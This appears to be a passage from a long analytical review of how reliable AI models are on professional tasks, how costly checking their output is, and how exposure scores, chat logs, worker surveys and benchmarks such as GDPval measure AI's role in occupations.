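The same reasoning gives a rule for somebody who has to use the AI on every task or not at all. Let λ be the density of known points, meaning the average number per unit of the line. If the points fall at random, the average gap is 1/λ long and the average squared length is 2/λ². A task is twice as likely to land in a gap that is twice as long, so the average gap around a task is the second figure divided by the first, or 2/λ. A sixth of that is 1/(3λ), the average error variance a user meets. The average payoff is therefore 1 − 1/(3λq), and relying on the AI blindly is worthwhile only if

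q ≥ 1/(3λ).

Somebody who used the average gap of 1/λ instead would get a threshold of 1/(6λ), which is half as strict as it should be.

### Better coverage and better warnings

A developer can add known points or give users a signal that shows which answers are doubtful, and the two have different effects. When q is 0.25, Gans's formulas give the following average payoffs per task.

| Density of known points | User relies on every answer | User sees each task's error variance and relies only on good enough answers |
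|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | −0.33 | 0.26, using the AI on 50% of tasks |
| λ = 2 | 0.33 | 0.46, using the AI on 78% of tasks |

At the lower density, a user who can't tell when the AI will be wrong should not use it at all, even though it would help on half the tasks. A perfect warning signal lets the user rely on it for those tasks, though its answers are no better. When the density doubles, the user does reasonably well without the signal, which adds only 0.13. Warnings therefore help most where a model is mediocre or its mistakes do serious damage.

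Doubling the density leaves the coverage just as uneven. If the bridge gets twice as many pylons, with spans of 1 and 4 metres, the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer spans. This may be why people keep running into surprising failures while average scores rise. Spacing the points evenly would lower the blind user's threshold to 1/(6λ), the same reduction as doubling their number. A developer who can add only one point should put it in the middle of the longest gap, even though the score on a benchmark that weights every gap equally would rise wherever the point went.

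Gans's model leaves out a great deal. Real tasks differ in many ways at once, and most professional answers are not numbers. Losses in the model grow in proportion to the error variance, which understates the harm from disastrous errors, though Gans also considers a version in which losses grow faster. The model also assumes that more coverage never makes an answer worse, but a new version of a real language model may fail at something the old one could do.

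The conclusion about averages depends most on the assumption that a user's tasks fall evenly along the line. People write most about problems that come up often, so a lawyer's everyday questions probably cluster near the known points. Users would then meet fewer long gaps than the bridge implies, and an average score could even understate how reliable the model is on their tasks, though it would still not show how reliability differs from one task to the next.

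No signal catches every error, not even the model's own confidence. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found confident errors on 4 of 60 legal cases for ChatGPT, 9 for Perplexity and 19 for Meta AI. A lawyer who checked only the hesitant answers would have missed all of these errors.

### The consultants experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) reports the best-known evidence of uneven reliability, a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Most of the consultants were early in their careers, and their results could affect their bonuses. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and training materials on writing prompts.

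One group of 385 consultants did 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, such as inventing a shoe for a neglected market, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The other 373 had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers had tested and adjusted this task in advance so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a user only pasted in the instructions and documents.

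| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks that suited the model** | | | |
| Quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| **Misleading task** | | | |
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Time taken, in minutes | 37.7 | 30.9 | 26.2 |
| Coherence of the argument, from 1 to 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it also worked about 25% faster, and the weaker half gained more. On the misleading task, consultants with GPT-4 were right less often, yet graders who didn't know the correct answer found their arguments more coherent. Even among wrong answers, the GPT-4 users' arguments scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher. A manager who judges a recommendation by how well it reads would therefore have been less likely to notice the mistake. Consultants who also received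 training materials were right less often than those who had only GPT-4, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

The experiment shows that skilled people with something at stake, doing familiar work, can fail to notice that they have moved from a task the model does well to one it does badly. It does not show how often consultants meet such tasks, because it included only one, which the researchers had designed to mislead.

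That result is dated. GPT-4 is more than three years old, and a current model that reasons before answering would probably compare the interviews with the spreadsheet correctly. Small models have also become dependable on some routine work. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 draft 140 one-page briefs from companies' financial filings and found no errors except those planted on purpose.

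But models' failures have changed faster than people's knowledge of them. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that a new version may bring any task within a model's abilities. Gans points out that cautious users may miss such improvements because they learn about a model only from the tasks they give it. A consultant who stopped using AI for brand analysis in 2023 has no reason to discover that it has improved, and would not learn this from using it successfully for shoe ideas.

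### When checking costs less than doing the work

Users who can't tell which answers are wrong can check all of them, but this takes time. Lijo describes two analysts who use a model for a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One compares the draft with the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes, but leaves the two errors for somebody else to deal with.

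Checking also limits how much time a model can save, however good it is. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of finished work products, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review somebody else's attempt. Even if the model produced a perfect draft instantly, an expert who reviewed every draft could work at most 3.7 times as fast (404/109). If reviewing took as long as doing the work, the model would save no time.

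Lijo also works out how long somebody should check. Let e be the share of drafts that contain an error, κ the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, R the time needed to repair it, and c the time it costs later if nobody finds it. Suppose that the chance of an error surviving V minutes of checking is exp(−V/κ). One more minute then saves, on average,

e × exp(−V/κ) × (c − R)/κ

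minutes of later trouble. Checking should stop when this falls to one minute, which gives

V = κ × ln(e × (c − R)/κ).

Suppose an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to fix, but leads to ten hours of lost time if missed. If 10% of drafts contain an error, it is worth checking each one for about 12 minutes. If 1% do, it is worth checking for less than a minute, and below 0.85%, checking takes more time than it saves.

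Putting the best V back into e × exp(−V/κ) gives κ/(c − R), or 0.85%, which does not depend on e. A model that improves from 10% errors to 1% saves the careful worker more than 11 minutes a draft, but just as many errors get through because the worker checks less. Making errors easier to find does reduce the number that get through. The exact result depends on Lijo's assumptions about how people search, and it fails for short documents where someone can check every line.

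A firm would also have to check many drafts before it could conclude that checking is unnecessary. To be 95% confident that a model's error rate is below 0.85%, it would need to check 352 drafts of the same kind of work and find no errors. It should arguably repeat this for each new model.

Lijo applies the same accounting to the misleading task given to consultants. GPT-4 with training saved 11.5 minutes per consultant but raised the share of wrong answers by 24.5 percentage points. It was worth using only if a wrong recommendation took less than about 47 minutes (11.5/0.245) to correct. For GPT-4 without training the threshold is 49 minutes, and few errors in advice to a chief executive can be corrected that quickly.

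The work needed to check a model's output depends mostly on the kind of error. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on legal drafting, distinguishes errors that appear in a text from omissions. A lawyer can search a database and find out within a minute whether a cited case exists. An omission is as hard to spot in a memo as in a summary, and the only sure way to find a missing ruling is to repeat the research. A New York judge has complained of AI-generated filings that leave out decisions of the state's own appeal courts.

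Other models can do some of the checking, but omissions are hard for them too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through a range of AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven that no system found were all omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, which matter because somebody has to investigate each one.

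Source passages make checking faster, but explanations may not make it more accurate. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether AI-generated answers about a document were right. Some had only the document, some also had passages picked out by a search program, and some had an explanation written by a language model. Both aids saved time, but people who read the explanations relied more on the answers and missed more of the wrong ones. For complicated questions, people may still have judged most accurately from the whole document.

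Some tasks therefore take nearly as much work to check as to do. If the importer's lawyer has not read the thirty decisions, they will have to read most of them to judge whether the memo fairly describes the disagreement between them. A lawyer who knows the area well can check the memo much faster, so the same draft may save an expert a day but save a beginner almost no time.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that this problem will grow because the cost of producing work with AI is falling faster than the cost of checking it. It predicts that firms under pressure to automate will skip the checking and let hidden errors build up. In the theoretical model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a small improvement in the AI can suddenly switch a worker from doing a task personally to delegating it, or from checking the result to accepting it unread.

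### Whether people catch the errors

Surveys suggest that many people hardly check model output, although the discussion so far assumes that they check it sensibly. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees trusted a model's output without checking it. More than half reported making mistakes at work because they relied on models too much.

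*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

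| | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group got the leading diagnosis right in roughly 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. Doctors usually avoided being misled, but not often enough to reassure a hospital. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether doctors would do better with no advice than with advice that is sometimes wrong. Half of the recommendations given to the second group also contained serious errors, far too many for a real product.

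People miss errors partly because they look closely only when something seems odd. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study of 22 professional analysts verifying data analyses by an AI. They began by checking what the AI had done, and waited until something looked wrong to ask whether the result made sense. The consultants' wrong but coherent recommendations would have given these analysts little reason to go further.

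Another reason is that people may defer to a machine more than to a colleague. In an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, described in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, participants were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI system had given it. Bad experiences may lead people to check more. Among the 380 students surveyed in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, those who had repeatedly come across invented citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. The survey doesn't establish whether finding invented citations led students to check more, since students who check more also find more.

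How reliable people believe a model to be probably matters as much as how reliable it is. Lijo tested this with an AI as the checker, which allowed exact control over the error rate. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed 40 briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure, and could look up the correct figures. When told the true error rate, it let no wrong figure through. When told the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. It corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so errors got through only because it looked up too few figures. People may behave differently, but the consultants were also faster and more often wrong, which fits the same pattern.

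Warnings about particular answers seem to help people too. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating averaged the verdicts of three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

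This is close to the warning signal in Gans's model, although the design cannot separate the effect of the lights from that of the benchmark figure. The signal was also easier to produce than it would be in a hospital, because the researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice. The three other models had no particular reason to share those errors, though they might well share a widespread misconception.

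## Matching model abilities to the tasks in occupations

Tests of summaries, consultation tools and medical advice measure how well a model does a particular task, but not how much of a lawyer's or analyst's job consists of such tasks. Researchers have estimated that share by rating the tasks in O*NET, classifying what people ask chatbots to do, and surveying workers. Their estimates differ a great deal, partly because some count activities, such as editing, and others count tasks with a purpose, such as preparing a legal opinion.

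### Exposure scores

The best-known exposure scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. For each of the 19,265 tasks then in O*NET, people and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a worker needs without lowering the quality. Quality counted as equal if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that a model had helped.

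Suppose the housing analyst's job consists of ten tasks, and raters label them as follows.

| Label | Meaning | The analyst's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| E1, directly exposed | A chatbot alone could halve the time | Summarising research, drafting letters, editing colleagues' papers |
| E2, exposed with software | Only extra software built on a model could halve the time | Sorting consultation responses, updating cost tables from a database, tracking bills, compiling briefings from internal files |
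| E0, not exposed | Neither could | Chairing meetings with tenants, negotiating with the finance ministry, advising the minister in person |

The occupation's main score, β, is the share of tasks labelled E1 plus half the share labelled E2:

β = 3/10 + 0.5 × 4/10 = 0.5.

E2 tasks count for half because the extra software they need requires investment. Eloundou and colleagues also give a lower bound, α, which counts only E1 tasks (0.3 here), and an upper bound, ζ, which counts E1 and E2 tasks in full (0.7).

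In most of their calculations, Eloundou and colleagues count O*NET's Core tasks twice as much as Supplemental ones. If six of the analyst's ten tasks are Core, the weights add up to 16. When all three E1 tasks and two of the four E2 tasks are Core, β is (6 + 3)/16, or 56%. When the E1 tasks are all Supplemental and the E2 tasks all Core, it is (3 + 4)/16, or 44%. The labels alone move the score by 12 points, and they fit policy analysts' work badly. Eloundou and colleagues found that weighting tasks by O*NET's importance ratings made no significant difference to their overall results, but it could still matter for a single occupation.

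β counts tasks rather than hours, so a score of 50% does not mean that a model could do half the job or save half the time. If the three E1 tasks took up 10% of the analyst's week, halving the time they need would save 5% of the week. The score also does not distinguish between helping workers and replacing them.

On average, the human raters labelled 15% of tasks as directly exposed, and 47% when tasks that need extra software were included. About 19% of American workers were in occupations with at least half of their tasks exposed by the β measure. That share falls to 3% if only direct exposure counts and rises to 49% if exposure through software counts in full. Exposure was concentrated in jobs that need long preparation. The share of workers in occupations with a β above one half was zero in the lowest of O*NET's five preparation levels, 34.5% in the second-highest and 26.5% in the highest.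 Exposure was high in occupations that rely on writing and programming and low in those that rely on science and critical thinking.

People and GPT-4 agreed much better on how many tasks were directly exposed than on which ones. They gave the same answer 80.8% of the time, but each marked only about one task in seven as directly exposed, and random marking at those rates would produce about 75% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only about 0.2. Agreement was better when tasks that needed extra software also counted as exposed, and better still for averages over whole occupations.

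The human raters were experienced at reviewing model output but mostly had no experience of the jobs. They usually labelled O*NET's Detailed Work Activities, general descriptions that several occupations can share, without knowing which occupation each one came from. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both an online merchant emailing order confirmations, which a model could write, and a casino cashier cashing cheques for gamblers, which requires somebody to hand over the cash.

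Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that competent work may require things that no list of tasks includes, and that one task may depend on another. If lists of tasks do not describe most of the work in an occupation, they write, the analysis would "largely be invalidated".

### What chat logs record

Exposure scores are predictions, but companies that run chatbots can see what people ask for and use software to assign each request to an O*NET activity. *Working with AI* (2025) does this for 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. People most often wanted help gathering information and writing, while the chatbot most often gave information, wrote, taught or advised.

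Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) adds a classification of conversations by what they produced. The classification covers chat and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, but not the company's coding tool. Among conversations about work, 20% produced documents and reports, 9% explanations, 7% email drafts, and 6% analyses and summaries. The last figure probably understates how often people use Claude to summarise, because a summary included in a report counts as part of the report.

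In the newest study, *Science at the Frontier* (2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji analysed over half a million scientific messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 people known to be academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of requests, and more often when the request called for more expertise.

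A large share of messages does not mean a large share of work. The number of messages about a task is

people who do the task × share of them who use AI for it × messages each of them sends.

In chat logs, a task's share of messages can differ from its share of users. Suppose 400 people in a firm write reports and 50 write code. If 20% of the report writers use a chatbot and send two messages each, they send 160 messages. If 80% of the programmers use it and send 20 each, they send 800. Programming makes up 83% of the messages, although twice as many people use the chatbot for reports. Chat logs also leave out people who don't use a chatbot and the work that users do without one.

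The companies also have different customers. *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* (The Decoder) reports that coding made up 35% of Claude's use in February 2026, which reflects Claude's popularity with programmers. Much of Claude's use is unrelated to work. That month, 42% of conversations on its website were personal and 12% were coursework, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026).

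The hardest step is inferring a user's occupation from a conversation. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, found that 16.8% of work messages to ChatGPT concerned a task associated with an occupation other than the user's. Among messages specific to some occupation, the figure was 43.5%. These figures imply that about 39% of work messages (16.8/43.5) were specific to an occupation and the rest concerned tasks that people in many jobs do. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026), gives the example of a small-business owner who uses ChatGPT to review a contract. Anyone who inferred the user's job from that message would take the user for a lawyer.

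Matching sessions to tasks can also undercount an occupation's work. Managers made up 23% of respondents to Anthropic's survey of Claude users, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for things other than managing, which may be true. But a manager who asks for a clearer email to a struggling employee is managing, even though the request looks like editing. Some of the gap could also come from managers being more willing to answer surveys.

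### Asking workers

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by asking people what their job was. They surveyed about 5,000 American adults under 65 in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Workers typed in their job title, and software matched it to an occupation. The survey then showed them the ten Detailed Work Activities most important to that occupation, according to O*NET's ratings. Workers ticked the ones they did and marked those for which they regularly used generative AI. On average, they reported doing 4.7 of the ten.

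Adoption rates, the share of people doing each task who use AI for it, were highest for analysing and interpreting information and for writing.

| Task | Share of people doing it who use AI for it |
|---|---|
| Read documents to gather technical information | 61.3% |
| Prepare research reports | 60.7% |
| Analyse data for trends or relationships | 57.5% |
| Research laws, precedents or other legal data | 50.1% |
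| Prepare health or medical documents | 14.6% |
| Check materials or documents for accuracy or compliance | 7.9% |
| Drive trucks or other vehicles to or at work sites | 0% |

The importer's lawyer and the housing analyst both spend much of their time on tasks near the top of this list. Even so, no task had a rate above 70%, and fewer than 3% of tasks had a rate above 50%. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". According to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which reports later rounds of the survey, 40.5% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in August 2026, down from 45% in May. Time spent using it made up 5.3% of all work hours, including the hours of people who did not use it.

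Bick and colleagues then tested how well exposure scores predict these rates, and report that the scores explain 5% to 53% of the variation across occupations (100% would be a perfect prediction). One older score, from 2018, explained less than 1%. Of the three measures by Eloundou and colleagues, α explained 4.5%, β 40% and ζ 50%. Tasks that needed extra software in 2023 were therefore a much better guide to where people use AI in 2026 than tasks that needed only a chatbot, which makes sense because companies have since built a lot of that software. Newer models also give notably different ratings when they apply the same method, according to work that Bick and colleagues cite.

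Whether people use AI depends on more than its ability to do their tasks. Exposure scores predicted that 54% of receptionists would use it, but only 7.6% did. Among data entry keyers, 26.7% used it, against a prediction of 56.1%, although Anthropic estimated in January 2026 that Claude was proficient in large parts of their job. Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers use AI less than predicted because they often follow fixed procedures, handle confidential data, or have less technical skill. Chief executives used it more than predicted (79.7% against 52.4%), which Bick and colleagues attribute to their freedom to choose how to work. That explanation is less convincing for laundry workers, who also used AI far more than predicted. Some of the largest gaps are probably due to chance, because the study included occupations with as few as 20 respondents.

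Much of the variation in AI use is between individuals. The task alone explained about 11% of the variation in whether people used AI for it. Adding who the person was raised this to 44%, whereas adding their age, sex, race and education instead barely raised it. People who had used AI for at least six months used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation with the same number of tasks, though some of them were probably keener on AI to begin with. People were also more likely to use AI for a given task if their other tasks were ones for which AI use is common, which suggests that people learn to use it on one task and then apply it to others.

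A low adoption rate is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do the task. In its June survey of about 9,700 frequent Claude users, Anthropic asked directly what share of their tasks AI could do. Across occupations, people generally thought AI could do more of their tasks than Anthropic saw people doing with Claude, but fewer than the theoretical exposure scores implied. Those with at least 15 years' experience gave a share about ten percentage points lower than those in their first year. They may know more about what the work requires, but their work may also differ from a beginner's, even in the same occupation.

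Bick and colleagues offer a formula that shows how the different kinds of data fit together. The proportional gain in output from AI is

Σ (ω × a × g),

summed over all tasks, where ω is the task's share of all work, a is its adoption rate, and g is the gain in productivity when somebody uses AI for it. If preparing reports made up 20% of work, 45% of people used AI for it and their output rose by 50%, the gain from that task would be 0.2 × 0.45 × 0.5, or 4.5%. Exposure scores are rough guesses about g. The survey measures a directly and estimates ω from the number of people who do each task, not the hours they spend on it. Chat logs mix ω and a with the number of messages people send.

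### Editing a document or preparing a report

If these methods measured the same thing, they would produce similar lists of the tasks that account for most AI use. Bick and colleagues calculated how AI use is divided among 332 O*NET activities, a coarser grouping than the one workers saw, in their survey and in logs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The table shows the correlation between each pair of results, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

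| Pair | Correlation of shares | Correlation of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Survey and ChatGPT | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Survey and Claude | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Survey and Copilot | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| ChatGPT and Claude | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| ChatGPT and Copilot | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Claude and Copilot | 0.08 | 0.62 |

The correlations between the sources' shares are all below 0.4. The rankings agree better, because a few activities with very large shares in one source and small shares in the others strongly affect the first column. The ten largest activities account for 46% to 61% of use in the chat logs but only 22% in the survey.

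The next table gives the largest activity in each source, with the share of American workers whose occupation includes it in O*NET.

| Activity | Workers whose occupation lists it | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing documents | 2.4% | **15.1%** | 3.7% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Designing computer systems and applications | 11.5% | 0.5% | **16.7%** | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Gathering information | 6.6% | 3.5% | 0.7% | **23.2%** | 0.5% |
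| Directing an organisation's operations | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | **4.1%** |

More than 15% of ChatGPT messages count as editing, yet only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists editing as a task. Far more people than that edit documents at work, but O*NET leaves editing out of most occupations because it is part of a larger task, such as preparing a report, drafting a legal document or writing up research.

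When the importer's lawyer pastes a draft memo into ChatGPT and asks it to make the third paragraph clearer, the software that classifies messages labels the request as editing, but the lawyer's task in O*NET is preparing a legal opinion. If the housing analyst makes the same request about a paper on rent control, the label is again editing, but the task is advising the government. Bick and colleagues give the example of an economics professor who asks for help analysing data. In O*NET, this would fall under researching topics in the professor's area of expertise, but the classifier may well choose data analysis, which is not on O*NET's list of tasks for that occupation.

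The last row of the table covers directing an organisation's operations. This is part of the job for 43% of workers and the largest category of AI use in the survey, but it hardly appears in the chat logs, because people ask chatbots for specific pieces of that work, such as a schedule, a spreadsheet formula or an email.

The survey has the opposite bias. It offered people ten activities from their own occupation, so a lawyer who used AI only to polish sentences had to mark a legal task or nothing. Its figure of 0.1% for editing therefore doesn't show that workers rarely edit with AI. When earlier rounds of the survey asked about basic activities instead, writing ranked first, as it does in OpenAI's data.

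Classification does not explain all of the disagreement. If it did, the sources should agree much better when the 332 activities are merged into nine broad groups. Merging raises the survey's correlation with ChatGPT from 0.11 to 0.58 and its correlation with Claude from 0.34 to 0.56. But Copilot's correlation with the survey rises only to 0.20, and its correlation with Claude remains close to zero. People probably use the three products for different things, but Bick and colleagues cannot separate this from the effect of classification.

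### Whether an occupation "is" writing or summarising

Most of what scientists ask ChatGPT concerns reading and writing, but this figure is a share of messages. It leaves out the hours in the laboratory, the conversations with colleagues, and every task for which the scientist didn't open ChatGPT. It therefore doesn't follow that science is mostly reading and writing, or that a model that does both well can do most of science.

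Using the logs to study particular occupations adds another error. Some researchers match conversations to O*NET tasks, then match those tasks to the occupations that list them, to measure how exposed each occupation is, including in studies of employment. If editing by lawyers, analysts and engineers is all assigned to the few occupations that list editing, those occupations look much more exposed than they are, and the others look less exposed than they are. Bick and colleagues conclude that such measures are probably inaccurate.

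O*NET's task lists understate how many jobs a good writing tool can affect, so they don't refute the weak claim that models can do many professional tasks well. Only 2.4% of workers have editing on their list, but a lawyer may spend most of a day writing and revising without the word "edit" appearing in the job description. Writing, summarising and gathering information are part of the work in a huge range of occupations, which supports the claim.

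This is not enough to support the strong claim, because an activity that accountants, lawyers and civil servants share does not explain why a client hires one of them rather than another. If the importer had needed only a well-written memo, a copy editor would have been enough. The lawyer's writing has a different purpose, and that changes what counts as good writing. A summary of thirty court decisions should cover the main rules if it is for a law student, but a summary for the importer should spend most of its length on the two decisions that could make the importer lose the case. A model that scores well on summaries in general may not pick out those two.

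Someone who believes the strong claim could reply that the distinction is only a matter of how O*NET labels the work. If preparing a legal opinion consists of finding cases, reading them, comparing them and writing up the result, then a model that does each step well can prepare the opinion. The lawyer can state the importer's purpose in the prompt, or an agent can find it in the client's file. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the steps add up to the task. Errors can build up from one step to the next, and deciding which step to take may be the difficult part. Exposure scores and usage data cannot test that assumption, because they do not record whether the finished opinion was good enough to send to the client.

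## Complete work products judged by professionals

To tell whether a model's legal opinion is fit to send, a lawyer has to read the whole opinion. Since 2025 several organisations have tested models this way on work from law, finance, medicine and other fields, with headline scores ranging from 2.5% to 60%. Only part of that range is explained by how quickly models improved over the period. The organisations also gave the models very different material to work with and defined success differently.

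### How to turn a job into a test

To use the importer's dispute as a test, a tester would ask the lawyer who handled it to write out the request, gather the contract, emails and court decisions, and hand over the four-page memo that went to the client. Other lawyers would check that the task is realistic and that the files contain enough to do it, and somebody would remove the names. The tester would then give a model the request and the files and collect its memo.

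In a blind comparison, another lawyer reads both memos without knowing who wrote which and picks the better one. The lawyer can consider anything, from a wrong figure to an ugly layout, and the standard is a real professional's work. But comparisons are slow, and lawyers often disagree about which memo is better.

The alternative is for specialists to write a list of criteria in advance, such as "finds that the seller gave no written notice of the delay", and for a judge to tick the ones the memo meets. This is easier to repeat, it shows where the model went wrong, and another model can do the ticking. But the specialists have to anticipate every way a memo could be good or bad, and unless they assign weights, overlooking a ruling that loses the case counts the same as leaving out a date. The score also doesn't compare the model with people. Unless professionals take the same test, readers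 can't tell whether 80% is better or worse than a typical lawyer would get.

### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. These are the occupations with the largest total wages in each sector, among those in which at least 60% of the tasks listed in O*NET are digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and each task went through about five human reviews. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared the models' products with the human one without knowing which was which, and each comparison took more than an hour.

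The graders could sometimes guess which product came from a machine. OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Two graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. To see what that does to the scores, suppose that every grader has the same chance p of recognising the better of two products, that their errors are independent, and that there are no ties. Two graders then agree with probability

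p² + (1 − p)²,

which is 71% when p is about 0.82. A model whose work was always worse than the expert's would still win 18% of comparisons, and one whose work was always better would win only 82%. Disagreement therefore pulls every score towards 50%. The real effect must be smaller for bad models, because GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. Graders presumably make fewer mistakes when one product is plainly worse.

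Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models that OpenAI tested at launch, and graders rated 47.6% of its products as good as or better than the expert's. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0%, o3 35.2% and o4-mini 29.1%. Claude did best on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly. Some of the losses were easy to fix. GPT-5's PDFs often contained black squares in place of characters, and a prompt telling it to check its files before submitting them removed the squares. The prompt and small changes to the software around the model together raised its win rate by about five points.

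Losing to an expert does not make a product useless. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts look again at a sample of GPT-5's losses. They thought 23% were actually better than the human version and rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, with about 3% in the catastrophic group. Most of the rest were acceptable but weaker than the expert's. If the sample is typical, about 71% of the losing products were usable, and adding the wins gives

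0.39 + 0.61 × 0.71 = 0.82.

So GPT-5 matched or beat a very experienced professional about two times in five, and produced something usable about four times in five.

The choice between these two standards also decides how much time the model saves. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. The average time is

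M + R + (1 − w) × H,

where M is the model's time, R the time to review, H the time to do the task by hand, and w the share of products the expert accepts. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes, R 109 and H 404. If the expert accepts only the 39% that beat human work, the average is 360 minutes, so the expert works 1.12 times as fast as without the model. GPT-4o's win rate was so low that using it would have slowed the expert down. The break-even rate is (M + R)/H, or about 28% for GPT-5. An expert who accepted the 82% that were usable would work 2.2 times as fast and hand over weaker work.

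Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the test leaves out work that depends on tacit knowledge, confidential personal data, specialised company software or talking to people. The models it evaluated are also several generations old, and its launch scores show only roughly where models stood at its release. Its design has had a more lasting influence, as later testers have copied it or reacted against it.

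### The MIT study of short text tasks

GDPval covers 44 occupations in depth, while *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT's FutureTech research group, covers nearly all occupations in less depth. The paper's July 2026 version reports 60,845 ratings of model output on 6,648 O*NET tasks.

GPT-4 first identified the O*NET tasks that a model could make at least 10% faster, which were 62.6% of the list. GPT-5 then wrote short scenarios of about 150 words for each task, containing all the facts needed to do it. Each scenario went to five of 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, which had to answer in at most 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the job rated the answers from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see them, without knowing that AI had written them. A score of 7 meant that the answer was just good enough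 to use without edits, 8 that it was as good as an average worker's, and 9 that it was better.

| Standard | Share of answers that met it |
|---|---|
| Usable without edits | 60.0% |
| As good as an average worker's | 49.7% |
| Better than an average worker's | 27.0% |

These are averages over all 41 models, including weak ones. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models gave usable answers about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that continues, models will complete 88% to 97% of such tasks to the minimum standard by 2030. They call this an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

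The title refers to the shape of this progress. A wave would hit short tasks first and then suddenly reach longer ones, while a tide lifts them all at once. The researchers fitted the equation

ln(P / (1 − P)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(T),

where P is the chance that an answer is usable and T is the time the task takes a person, in minutes. It gives 67% for a 15-minute task, 63% for an hour and 57% for ten hours, which is a very gentle fall. For comparison, they cite work by the research organisation METR on software and research tasks, where the coefficient was −1.08 instead of −0.27. With that slope, a model that succeeds 60% of the time on one task would succeed 34% of the time on a task ten times as long. With the gentle slope it would still succeed 53% of the time.

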